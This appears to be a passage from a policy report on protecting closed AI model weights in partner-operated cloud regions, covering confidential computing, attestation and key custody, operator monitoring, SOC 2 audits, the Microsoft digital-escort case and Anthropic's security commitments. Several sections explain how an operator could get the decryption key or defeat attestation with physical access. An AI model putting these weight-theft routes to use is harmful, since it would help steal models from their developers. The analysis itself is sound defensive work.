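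The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to Reuters. Otaiba said in May 2026 that the country was "not hedging" and was "all in on American tech". In its July rule, BIS supports the Emirati case by calling the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods.

But the promise may not cover every Emirati institution. Park notes that ADIA and Mubadala, both state funds, still invest in China. Mubadala is also one of the new partners in OpenAI's November agreements. These investments are weak evidence of a danger to weights, because investing in a Chinese company does not give that company access to OpenAI's models, but they do show that the UAE has not cut all its economic ties with China.

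Saudi Arabia has kept a more direct connection to Huawei, whose cloud business has operated in the kingdom since September 2023. A developer considering Humain would want to know whether it shares suppliers, networks or staff with Huawei, although Huawei's presence in the country does not mean it is involved in Humain's data centres.

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that deep ties with America change the region's incentives. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees a "lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf. G42 relies on American chips, which Washington could cut off. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so Abu Dhabi would lose money if a theft damaged those companies.

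This is a good reason to expect G42's leaders to protect the weights they host. It applies less to an individual employee, who may have no stake in the partnership and could sell a copy without the leaders' knowledge. The argument also holds only if Washington would find out, and copying a model may leave no trace outside the operator's own logs.

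## Can encryption keep the operator away from the weights it hosts?

Encryption can probably keep an operator's remote administrators away from the weights, as long as the operator controls neither the decryption key nor the checks required to release it. It is much less reliable against an operator that has the machines in its own building and time to work on them.

Encryption on disk and on the network stops protecting the weights once an ordinary server loads them into memory. Cloud servers usually run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The hypervisor can normally read every virtual machine's memory, so an administrator who controls it could copy the loaded weights. Some methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for a large AI model.

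Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The machine still decrypts the weights, but only inside memory that the hypervisor cannot read.

### From a protected start to a running model

The processor first starts a virtual machine in a protected mode and encrypts the machine's memory with a key it generates and never reveals. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it can read the memory only in encrypted form. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV.

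The accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, needs a protected mode too, or the weights would be exposed as soon as they reached it. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a Google service that also encrypts data travelling between the processor and the accelerator. At this stage the developer has to trust Intel or AMD, and usually Nvidia, including the low-level software each company supplies with its chips.

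The next step is attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine loads as it starts, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. It puts the fingerprint in a report, along with a fresh random number from whoever requested the report, so that nobody can submit an old report. It then signs the report with a secret key that traces back to the chip's maker. The developer must trust that the chip maker vouches only for genuine chips and that nobody has extracted a chip's signing key.

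A service called a verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. A match shows that the approved software is running, but not that it is safe. If the approved software contained a maintenance command that printed the weights, the machine would still pass. The developer therefore depends on the people who wrote the software and on whoever maintains the list.

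If the report passes, a key service sends the decryption key in a form that only the attested machine can open. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts serving users. The developer relies on the key service's administrators not to release the key to anyone else.

A very large model may need several machines, each of which must verify the others. Google's technical brief on Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models in Google's own data centres for users' devices, says the machines attest to one another and encrypt their connections before any of them processes a user's data. Without such checks, one unprotected machine in the group could expose its share of the weights.

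### If the operator runs the checks

An operator that runs the key service can release the key to an ordinary machine and decrypt the stored weights there, without having to defeat the hardware. An operator that runs only the verifier can also obtain the key by adding its own altered software to the approved list, because the key service releases the key to any software the verifier approves.

If the key service in S3NS's region held the key to Gemini, confidential computing would give Google little protection against a decision by S3NS's management. It could still stop a single dishonest administrator if S3NS gave control of the keys to different people.

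Google has begun to let customers use an outside verifier. According to Lugani and Narjala, Intel's verification service became generally available in June 2026 for Confidential Space, a Google product for companies that want to pool data without showing it to one another. Intel checks the machine before the key is released, so the customer does not have to rely on Google for that check. A customer using Intel's processors already has to trust Intel, so using its verifier does not add another company to trust.

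A developer could go further and keep the key service on its own premises, outside the region. But one of the main reasons to buy a sovereign cloud is that it can keep running when cut off from the outside, and the model's machines need the key whenever they restart. If the region lost its connection to the developer, or an American order made the developer withhold the key, the region would gradually lose the ability to run the model. Google promises that a Dedicated region can run independently for months, but that would not help a French ministry whose AI model needed a key from California.

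The developer could instead put a sealed key device inside the region and program it with the developer's own rules. The operator would then physically hold both the device and the servers. Either the developer can shut the model down from abroad or the region can restart it without the developer, and the developer prefers the first arrangement while the operator prefers the second.

### Gemini on a customer's own server

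Google has put closed weights on machines outside its own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, its product for customers' premises. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that Gemini would be available on it. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of the product. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no outside network connection. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, while Google manages the software.

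Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says that confidential virtual machines and attestation protect both "model weights and prompt data in use". This is Google's claim about its own product, but Google's own model is at risk if the claim is wrong.

The customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators in a specified configuration, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Under Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, the customer also obtains an access code for Intel's certificate service and passes it to Google. The code gives access to certificates that help prove an Intel chip is genuine, but it does not decrypt the weights.

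After installation, the server must stay in constant contact with Google so that attestation can continue. Google Cloud says that if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it returns. A thief who unplugged the network cable would have half an hour with the running model. The rule doesn't stop someone from tampering with the server while it stays connected.

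The customer keeps a good deal of control over the machine. It holds the password to Dell's management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server remotely. The prescribed order also includes Dell's "Keep Your Hard Drive" service, which lets the customer keep failed disks. Neither arrangement should reveal the weights if the encryption works, but both show how much Google depends on that encryption. In an ordinary data centre, Google's own staff would hold the password and destroy the disks.

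Google's installation and operation pages explain attestation but not who holds the key to the weights. Google probably does, since it manages the software and runs the attestation service that the server contacts. If so, a local operator using this version would control neither the attestation service nor the key, which is the best arrangement for the developer.

In July 2026 the connected version was still a preview that customers could use only for evaluation and testing. Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* lists 15 countries where it was available, including Germany and the United States but not France, China or any Gulf state, so for now it has little relevance to the regions there.

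Google's documentation lists only one model for it, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Google was offering Indian companies the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash through another product. Sambi announced in April that the "latest" Flash models were in preview on newer Nvidia chips, so the list may be out of date or cover only the H200 server. If the list is accurate, Google has been sending out an older and smaller model, whose theft would do it less harm.

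### What Cirrascale claims

Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced on 22 April 2026 that it would offer Gemini on Distributed Cloud in its own data centres or its customers'. It sells connected and fully air-gapped versions. The most detailed account comes from its chief executive, Dave Driggers, who said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that the model is "full blown Gemini".

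Driggers claimed that the model exists only in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone". Driggers also claimed that the server switches itself off and records a marker if anyone violates the confidential computing protections, after which the machine has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

VentureBeat adds that even physical possession of the server does not give access to the weights. The article cites no test of this claim, which is stronger than Google's promise to protect weights in use. Cirrascale's product page discusses the safety of customers' data but makes no claim about theft of the weights.

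Driggers' first claim must be incomplete. He also said that customers who never connect to an outside network can get a new version of Gemini by exchanging their server for one that already has it. A server loses power during shipping, so the new model must travel on a disk or other lasting storage. Google's specification for the connected version includes six large disks, about 92 terabytes in all, for the confidential virtual machines' data. Driggers probably means that the *decrypted* weights exist only in volatile memory.

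If so, the safety of the weights on a stolen server depends on where the key is. A thief who took the machine would have an encrypted copy of Gemini, which is useless without the key. But a disconnected server cannot get the key from Google when it restarts, so something at the site has to check the machine and release the key. Neither Driggers nor Google has publicly explained what that is or who controls it. If Cirrascale's staff controlled it, they would have the power to release the key, which Google appears to keep for itself in the connected version.

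The air-gapped offer is also hard to reconcile with Google's descriptions. Google's connected version stops working after half an hour offline, but Driggers says the Cirrascale server needs a connection only to load a new model. Google describes the hardware for its air-gapped version as "Google-supplied", while Driggers describes the Cirrascale server as completely outside Google. Google may have supplied hardware that Cirrascale then bought, or it may have given Cirrascale a separate version. The companies should be able to clarify this easily, and a developer considering a similar deal would need to know which it is.

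The two accounts also differ over who installs the software. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) reports that Cirrascale does it, whereas Google's documentation requires a Google technician. Attestation makes this difference less important, because it is partly meant to remove the need to trust the installer. Altered software would produce the wrong fingerprint.

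Cirrascale shows that Google will let another company house Gemini's weights, although Cirrascale is not a partner-operated region. Driggers hopes to sell the service in smaller countries where Google has no cloud region, and each sale there could place the weights with a new custodian. *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* allows a similar arrangement, since a trusted partner may operate it instead of Google.

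### What the chip makers promise

Nvidia's claims about Distributed Cloud focus on protecting the customer's data. In *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, Buck writes for Nvidia that its chips keep prompts and training data hidden even from "the infrastructure operators", but he does not mention weights in that sentence. An earlier Nvidia post, Hecht's *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, does say that model owners can protect their models against unauthorised access and tampering.

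Dell claims that models and data stay encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". This covers the transfer to the GPU, but not whether the weights remain encrypted in GPU memory.

All these companies are selling the product, and there is little independent evidence about it. The closest public review is of Private AI Compute, which uses similar methods in Google's own buildings. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, examined that system using documents and code references from Google. It noted that its review did not fully cover several components, including the attestation between the front-end servers and the part that runs the model. The review is still useful, but a developer cannot learn from it how secure a server would be in someone else's building.

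### An operator with the machine in its hands

A chip maker's threat model is its list of attacks that a product should withstand. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all aim to stop attacks by an administrator who controls the hypervisor, but their threat models exclude at least some attacks by a person with physical possession of the machine.

Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that defeat some of these protections using physical access to the hardware. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent such attacks.

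Chip makers assume good physical security. That is fair for an ordinary cloud region, where the vendor guards the building and confidential computing protects customers from hackers and the vendor's remote staff. In a partner-operated region, the operator is responsible for physical security, and the operator is the company the developer wants to keep out.

Physical attacks can also undermine attestation. If someone extracted a chip's signing key, they could sign a false report for an unprotected machine, and the key service might send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. Chip makers can withdraw their approval of a compromised chip once they know about it, but by then the thief may already have the weights.

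A developer can reduce this danger by releasing keys only to particular machines at known addresses. Google takes a step toward this by collecting the identification numbers of each server and its disks before installation. The prescribed server also comes with Dell's component verification, which compares the delivered parts with a factory record. This should reveal a part swapped during shipping, but it is less useful against an owner who has the server for years.

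Cirrascale's tamper marker could help if it responds to the right kinds of interference, but Driggers did not specify which kinds trigger it. It also has to be triggered before the weights leave the machine. If the marker were discovered only at the next service visit, Google would learn that it had lost the model but would not get it back. An air-gapped site would also have no live connection for reporting the shutdown.

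Smaller deployments may also be easier to tamper with unnoticed. Some air-gapped machines fit in a rugged case that staff can carry, and Cirrascale's smallest deployment is a single server. An attacker could take such a machine to a workshop, though it would lose power on the way and need the key again. Guards at a large data centre would be more likely to notice someone working on a live rack for hours, unless they were complicit.

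### Which machines support it

For several years, confidential computing was mostly available on ordinary processors, which are too slow to serve a large model. It now works on some of the accelerators developers use, but support depends on the exact machine.

| Hardware | Evidence of support at Google |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Generally available in Confidential Space since June 2026 |
| Nvidia H200 | In the connected version of Distributed Cloud, a preview in July 2026 |
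| Nvidia Blackwell data-centre chips (B200 and B300) | Nvidia claims protection on Distributed Cloud, where Gemini was in preview in April 2026 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell chip | Preview in Google's public cloud in June 2026 |
| Google TPU 8tx | Announced in November 2026 |

The eight H200s in Google's prescribed server have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit, with little room left for users' requests. Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini models, so it is unclear whether the largest could run on one such server.

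The most capable models often run on much bigger systems. Buck mentions that OpenAI serves ChatGPT partly from Google's racks of 72 linked Blackwell chips, which he does not describe as confidential. To protect such a rack, designers must encrypt or isolate every connection between the chips as well as the memory. Nvidia advertised its next-generation rack, Vera Rubin, as its first to offer confidential computing across the whole rack. In announcing Google's Vera Rubin machines, Buck does not say whether customers can switch the feature on.

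Google's TPU 8tx combines its own accelerators with AMD processors. *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026) says the TPU 8tx provides "hardware-level confidential inference", which protects a model while it answers users. If Google used these machines for Gemini in a partner-operated region, it would no longer need to trust Nvidia, but it would still need to trust AMD. The operator would also still have the machines.

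The protection may be off even on a suitable chip. S3NS, for example, was renting out H100s before its confidential virtual machines were qualified. A developer should ask for an attestation report from the actual machine before sending it any weights.

Apple has found these methods good enough to extend its Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles AI requests from its devices, to Google's data centres. According to Lugani and Narjala, the arrangement combines Intel's and Nvidia's protections with Google's own security chip and runs open-source software on the host machines, so outsiders can inspect the code. This is a serious endorsement, because Apple's requirements are strict. But Apple's stated aim is to protect its users' privacy, and the machines are in buildings that Google has its own reasons to guard well.

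### Who is shut out

The table gives a judgement for each kind of person at an operator, assuming that the developer has chosen supported hardware and that the approved software has no serious flaw.

| Who wants the weights | Developer controls the key and the attestation check | Operator controls either one |
|---|---|---|
| A remote administrator | Probably shut out | Can get the weights if the job includes control of the key or the list of approved software |
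| A technician working alone | Probably shut out, unless the person has specialist skills and time alone with the machine | Much the same, unless an administrator helps |
| The operator's management, or a government giving it orders | May succeed with time and expert help | Not shut out |

Confidential computing could therefore help a lot at S3NS or Bleu, where hundreds of ordinary administrative tasks would otherwise bring staff close to the weights. In China, American developers worry most about the state, which can order 21Vianet to give it physical access to its data centers and can send its own experts. Confidential computing would help least against that threat.

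Memory encryption fits Stargate UAE poorly for a different reason. G42 may have only a presence in the building, with no remote access for encryption to block. OpenAI would get more protection from putting its own guards, cameras and technicians in the server halls than from encrypting memory against administrators it already employs or trusts.

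## Who monitors the operator's staff and systems?

In a partner-operated region, the operator does most of the monitoring of its own staff, through its logs, cameras and alarms. The vendor, outside auditors and governments each see a small part of what the staff do. The developer may see little beyond its own software. If encryption cannot stop the operator's management from accessing the weights, the developer depends on someone noticing a theft and reporting it.

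A developer that learns its weights were stolen cannot get them back, but it can block the route the thief used before the thief uses it again to steal the next model. It can also warn people who might be harmed by misuse of the stolen model.

The table shows what each party could normally see. The last column gives judgements, and a private contract could change them.

| Who is watching | What they can see | How often | Would they tell the developer? |
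|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Logins, administrators' actions, alarms, entries to the building | Continuously | If a contract or law requires it, unless a secret order forbids it |
| Vendor | Its own engineers' visits, its updates, any measurements the operator shares | Whenever the operator lets information out | Probably, but it may not know |
| Outside auditors | Written procedures and samples of records | Usually once a year | No; they report to the company that hired them |
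| Local regulator | Assessors' findings and the operator's answers | In France, at qualification and in yearly audits | It has no obvious duty to |
| American government | Export paperwork and whatever its intelligence agencies learn | Irregularly | Possibly, if a warning would not expose its sources |
| Developer | Its own software and, if it runs the key service, each request for the key | Continuously, while the connection lasts | It would already know |

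### How a certified operator watches its staff

The SecNumCloud standard (ANSSI, 2022) requires a qualified operator to record, among other things, users' security-related activity, changes to access rights and system failures. The operator must keep these records for at least six months on a different physical machine from the one that produced them. An administrator who controls one server therefore can't hide a theft just by deleting that server's logs.

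Software searches the records for signs of an attack, and staff must acknowledge its alarms at least once a day. Every month, the operator also reviews entries to the server halls and access to backups.

These intervals are reasonable for detecting many kinds of misconduct but long for detecting a theft of weights. Someone with a fast connection can copy out a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours, well before a daily check. A technician with permission to enter the hall who walks out with a disk might go unnoticed until the monthly review.

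S3NS goes further than the standard requires. Vuillard, its security director, says the company's own security operations centre looks for abnormal behaviour in the infrastructure, and a second team at Thales also watches. He told Thales that no other qualified provider works this way. The Thales team could catch a dishonest employee whom colleagues had missed. But Thales controls S3NS, so its team is a weaker check on decisions by S3NS's management.

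There is a good argument that a certified operator watches its staff more closely than a vendor does in its ordinary regions. S3NS has about 200 employees, so unusual behaviour should stand out more than it would among thousands of engineers across many regions. Its administrators use dedicated, isolated workstations, and outsiders regularly check its work. A large vendor mostly designs its own internal controls and publishes only what it chooses.

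The argument is persuasive when the thief is a single dishonest employee, although no public comparison measures how many thefts either kind of region would catch. It fails if the operator's leaders approve the copying, because the people who read the alarms work for them. It also depends on French rules, and the public documents on 21Vianet's audits and G42's Regulated Technology Environment are much less specific about who reads the logs and how quickly.

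Even a vigilant operator may not tell the developer what it finds. ANSSI's standard entitles a customer to all recorded events that concern it, on request. A developer that rented machines in its own name would be a customer and could ask every week. If a hospital bought access to the model as a ready-made service, the hospital would be the customer, and the developer would need a contract to get the same records. A developer that first suspected a theft after seven months might find that the operator had already deleted the records.

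### Logs of the vendor's visits

Cloud vendors offer customers tools for monitoring the vendors' staff. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes one tool that shows customers when Google's personnel access their data and another that lets customers authorise it beforehand. Microsoft's *Use transparency logs*, an archived page about a preview feature for sovereign customers, describes records of Microsoft engineers' access during outages and support cases.

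These tools address customers' worry about the American vendor. But in a partner-operated region, a log that covers only Google's or Microsoft's employees omits the operator's staff, who have the most access.

Some of the vendor's access goes unrecorded too. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the kinds of access that Access Transparency doesn't log, including access that the law forbids Google to disclose and access by Google's standard automated systems, whose code several people must review before it runs. Excluding automated systems is sensible, because logging every automatic backup would bury the important entries. But the log would omit access made under a secret order or by a malicious program that had passed review.

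The logs also cover only content that the customer uploaded. They would probably cover a developer's own weights if it uploaded them to machines it rented. If Google's staff installed Gemini as part of a Google service, the weights might not count as any customer's content.

S3NS may become an exception. Patience lists "Admin Access Transparency" among the services awaiting qualification in March 2026. Judging by its name, the tool probably reports on the region's administrators, who are S3NS's own staff. If so, customers would see some of what the operator does, which the tools described above do not show. But S3NS would still run the tool, and the developer would see the entries only if it was a customer or a customer shared them.

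### Telemetry that stays in the region

Logs can reveal confidential information even when they contain none of a customer's documents, such as which ministry uses a service, from which addresses and at what times. cloudtaser's *ANSSI SecNumCloud*, a guide from a security software vendor, says system logs, metadata and technical data must therefore stay in the European Union. In Google's design, the partner also controls what leaves the region through the Boundary Proxy.

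In an ordinary region, the vendor's security team can compare a strange login in Paris with a similar one in Singapore and recognise the same attacker. A sovereign region restricts data sharing to protect the privacy of customers such as hospitals, so the local team may see only the Paris login and the vendor may not hear about it at all. A developer that relies on the vendor for warnings would then miss evidence that could have helped protect the weights.

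The developer could still monitor the operator under this restriction. A security team in California could not read the raw logs, but the developer could employ people in Europe or hire a European monitoring company, so the logs would stay in the EU. The operator would have to agree, and its other customers might object if the logs also described their activity.

Vendors do receive some measurements. Beckett writes that both sides of such a partnership need equal access to the same reliability measurements, such as whether a service meets its availability target, computed the same way. Otherwise one side must accept the other's figures on trust, and the partner cannot defend its own performance. Such measurements might show that the storage system was busy at 3 a.m., but not that an administrator was copying a model.

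His principle could also apply to security. The developer and operator could agree on what counts as reading the weights file, and the operator could then report a daily count. If the model's machines had restarted twice but the operator reported three readings, the developer would have a reason to ask about the extra one. The count would reveal nothing about a patient or a ministry. But the developer would still need a way to check that the operator had counted honestly.

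### What a SOC 2 audit tests

For a SOC 2 report, an auditor tests a company's security controls, the rules and mechanisms it uses to prevent or detect problems. For example, a company may require a second employee to approve each administrator's access to stored weights. The auditor reads the rule, asks for a list of access sessions, and checks a sample of them for that approval.

Most cloud services depend on other companies, which auditors call subservice organisations. These may run the data centre, keep the backups or monitor the network. The audited company's management may choose between two ways of dealing with them in its report, according to an accounting guide reproduced by the Department of Labor (2022).

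Under the carve-out method, the auditor excludes the subcontractor's work from the examination. The accounting firm Schneider Downs explains that the report must still describe the services the subcontractor provides and the types of controls it should have. The report may therefore include a sentence such as "the subcontractor restricts access to the server halls" even though the auditor never checked whether it does.

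The alternative is the inclusive method, which requires the auditor to test both companies. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* adds that the auditor's opinion then covers both and that the report must make clear which company is responsible for each control. The inclusive method needs the subcontractor's cooperation, and Schellman, an audit firm, says companies use the carve-out when they can't be sure of getting it.

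If Delos commissioned a SOC 2 report that excluded its contractor, Arvato, under the carve-out method, the auditor could examine how Delos supervises Arvato but would not test how Arvato's administrators, who run the machines, use their accounts. The developer would need a separate report on Arvato, and would have to check that the two reports covered the same months and together included every relevant system.

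The carve-out is a legitimate method, and the SOC 2 report has to disclose it. But a buyer who sees "SOC 2" on a list of certificates may wrongly assume that the auditor tested everyone who runs the service.

Even an inclusive report cannot show that nobody copied the weights, because auditors test samples. Guidance that Tysiac summarises for the *Journal of Accountancy* covers both sampling and the choice of the period to examine. If an operator's staff had 2,000 access sessions in a year and a theft took place in one of them, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have a 1.25 percent chance of picking that session.

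An auditor might not recognise an administrator's theft of model weights. If the administrator had permission to enter the system and a colleague had approved the access, the control worked as written. The auditor also draws the sample from access records, so it would not include a theft that left no record.

A SOC 2 report can help a developer decide whether an operator is careful enough to trust with model weights, but the developer needs live records to find out about a theft promptly. If the report covers twelve months, a theft in the first week will be about a year old when that period ends, and the auditor then needs more time to write the report.

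### What regulators and governments check

French assessors work from a more demanding list. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* describes a grid that gives the minimum checks for every requirement. Assessors add checks to suit the design they are examining. An operator must meet every requirement for the services it wants to qualify.

According to Thales, ANSSI also examines the administrators' profiles and locations and the use of subcontractors. ANSSI's decision to qualify S3NS depends on S3NS keeping the commitments it made during the process. This gives ANSSI some power over S3NS between audits, because S3NS could lose a qualification it needs for government work.

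ANSSI uses that power mainly to benefit French customers. It might urge S3NS to warn an American developer of a theft, but the qualification decision does not mention developers. A regulator is also unlikely to warn anyone about copying that its own government ordered. This problem is more serious in China, where an assessor approved by the police ministry rated the region.

The American government does not routinely see what administrators at S3NS or 21Vianet do. Its export officials track chips and paperwork. Intelligence agencies might discover that a foreign government had an American model and tell the developer, but developers cannot count on this. The government can get much better information about the clouds it buys for itself, but even there it overlooked foreign engineers for years.

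### The digital escort case

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supported military operations. The department allowed only American citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle such data, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands.

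An engineer in China would file a request to work on a problem. An escort in the United States would accept it and meet the engineer in an online call. The engineer then sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's cloud.

The weakness was that many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. A Microsoft contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, and required a security clearance but only "highly preferred" technical skills. About 50 escorts at that contractor handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China. NIST, the American standards agency, advised that such escorts should be technically qualified, but its guidelines dealt with maintenance visits to physical sites.

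Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would not know if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He thought the arrangement at least provided "a recording and a witness". One escort expected someone to catch a harmful change eventually, but did not know whether they would catch it before it did damage. A recording is much less useful for protecting weights, because a thief may need only one copy.

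Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that it trained the escorts, and that it had further safeguards, including an internal review of requests and automated checks of code. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, said audit logs could also reveal problems. The case is strong evidence of poor supervision, but ProPublica did not establish that any of the engineers had attacked the government or stolen anything.

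Outside oversight was weak as well. Microsoft's 125-page security plan for the Defense Department in 2025 mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel", but not that some of those people were in China. ProPublica, which obtained the plan, reported that the department's IT agency accepted it. Microsoft chose and paid Kratos, the company that assessed its cloud, and demonstrated the escort process to it but not directly to federal officials. Kratos strongly denied that its clients could buy a favourable result.

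Government reviewers may approve a service even after noticing a problem. Newsmax's *Biden Officials Tied to Microsoft Cloud Adoption Now at Firm* (2026) relays a later ProPublica investigation, which reported that the government authorised Microsoft's government cloud although federal auditors complained of "a lack of confidence" in assessing its overall security.

Within days of the first report, Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud (Nextgov, *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems*, 2025). In August, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported.

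In September the Pentagon barred vendors from using staff in China for this work. It still allowed engineers in countries it did not consider adversaries, but now required their escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. According to ProPublica, the logs must also include the identities of the escort and the engineer, the commands they run and the settings they change.

ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that Congress wrote the ban into law in December and extended it to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law required the defence secretary to brief Congress by June 2026 and then annually for three years. The Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's question about the status of its investigation.

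Partner-operated regions use similar supervision when the vendor's engineers help with a fault. If someone outside the EU needs remote access to a customer's data, SecNumCloud requires the customer's consent and a secure gateway. A supervisor watches the session live and can forbid any action or demand an explanation. Microsoft's Data Guardian works much the same way.

SecNumCloud requires a background check for the person supervising these sessions, but does not require the supervisor to understand the system as well as the vendor's engineer does. The standard's general training rules may help, and S3NS's staff should be far better supervisors than people hired mainly for their clearances, because they run the region every day. But the vendor's engineers usually come in for problems that the operator's staff could not solve, so the supervisor may be unable to judge what the engineer is doing.

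The supervisor watches only the visitor. When the operator's own administrators work on the machines, the closest equivalent to this supervision is approval or review by another of the operator's employees.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They illustrate how adding an operator can change the chance of theft only slightly but greatly increase the chance that the developer never finds out. "Noticed" means the developer learns of the theft.

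| Route to the weights | Yearly chance of theft | Share noticed | Yearly chance of unnoticed theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-run region | 1% | Half | 0.5% |
| Partner-run region, through the vendor | 0.1% | Half | 0.05% |
| Partner-run region, through the operator | 1% | A tenth | 0.9% |
| Partner-run region, both routes | About 1.1% | About 14% | 0.95% |

The partner-run region cuts the risk from the vendor by nine tenths, because the vendor's staff no longer run the machines. The operator's staff add about as much risk as the region removed, so the total chance of theft rises only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. But the developer is far less likely to learn of a theft by the operator's staff than one by the vendor's staff, so the chance of an unnoticed theft almost doubles.

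Over ten years, the chance of at least one unnoticed theft would be about 4.9 percent in the vendor-run region and 9.1 percent in the partner-run one, and a developer that kept copies in both would face both risks.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the operator's staff are as likely to steal the weights as the vendor's staff are in an ordinary region. If close monitoring at a certified operator halved that chance to 0.5 percent, the total chance of an unnoticed theft would fall to 0.5 percent, the same as in the vendor-run region, even though the developer would still learn of only a tenth of the thefts by the operator's staff.

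### Contract terms and shared logs

A duty to report could help if the operator notices more thefts than it discloses. Suppose that the operator's own alarms catch half of the thefts by its staff, but the developer hears of only a tenth. A contract that required prompt notice of every suspected theft could raise the fraction the developer hears of to half. The yearly chance of an unnoticed theft would then fall from 0.95 to 0.55 percent. If the chance of theft by the operator's staff were also halved, it would fall to 0.3 percent, lower than in the vendor-run region.

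The operator would have to report suspected thefts as well as proven ones, within hours. If it waited for proof, it might spend weeks investigating, and it would have a commercial reason to conclude that nothing had happened.

The contract should also specify what the logs contain. The Pentagon's September rules are a useful model, because a record of the exact commands is much better evidence than a note that "maintenance" took place. The log should show each person or program that read the weights file, each new copy and each release of the key. The developer may also want the logs kept longer than SecNumCloud's six months, since a stolen model could take longer than that to appear elsewhere.

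Shared logs are more useful if the operator cannot edit them. The region could immediately copy each log entry to a second store controlled by the developer's European staff or an independent company. The data would stay in the EU, and the second copy would survive if an administrator later deleted the operator's. The operator could still suppress an entry before it left the machine, so the developer should compare the log with evidence from other sources.

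The model developer's best independent evidence may come from its own key service. If the service released the key three times but the operator's log showed two restarts, one release would need an explanation. Comparing these records would not detect someone who copied the weights from a running machine's memory.

A developer could also insist on an inclusive SOC 2 report and the right to send its own inspectors at short notice. During these visits, the inspectors could test whether alarms work, for instance by having an authorised person try to copy a dummy file and timing the response. The developer would learn more from such tests than from another yearly certificate about the share of thefts it could expect to notice.

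None of these terms would override a secret order from the operator's government. A developer worried about such an order should rely on records that come directly from equipment it controls.

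## What have AI developers promised about weights held by partners?

Anthropic made the most specific public promise about weights held by partners, in a since-replaced version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 2.2, dated May 2025, required Anthropic to document how its more dangerous models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with "a different set of safeguards".

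The standard was ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), under which Anthropic aimed to protect weights against most attackers. Anthropic had to map the likely attacks, control who could reach the weights, watch for intruders and plan regular audits. The partner clause referred to all these criteria, so on a plain reading Anthropic also had to explain how the audits would work in a partner's data centre.

But the clause required documentation rather than inspection. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the documentation was good enough, then shared it with the board. The clause did not require Anthropic to name the partners that held weights, or require partners to report thefts. When Anthropic put the standard into effect in 2025, it told the public only that partners had to provide "equivalent" security, and gave a few examples.

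### The dispute of November 2025

Anthropic said the standard covered attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams" and its own employees. The standard excluded governments that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic could not keep the promise about corporate espionage. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude in many ordinary data centres. An executive at one of them could send a team to the machines and have someone alter the access logs, or divert a new copy of the model to a different machine. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

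As evidence, Habryka cited Anthropic's paper on confidential computing, which describes protections that most data centres do not yet have. He complained that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, though he did not think the company was being especially reckless.

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of such a theft, and a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He offered no data for either estimate.

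Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. Clinton would not discuss particular partnerships, so outsiders could not check his answer.

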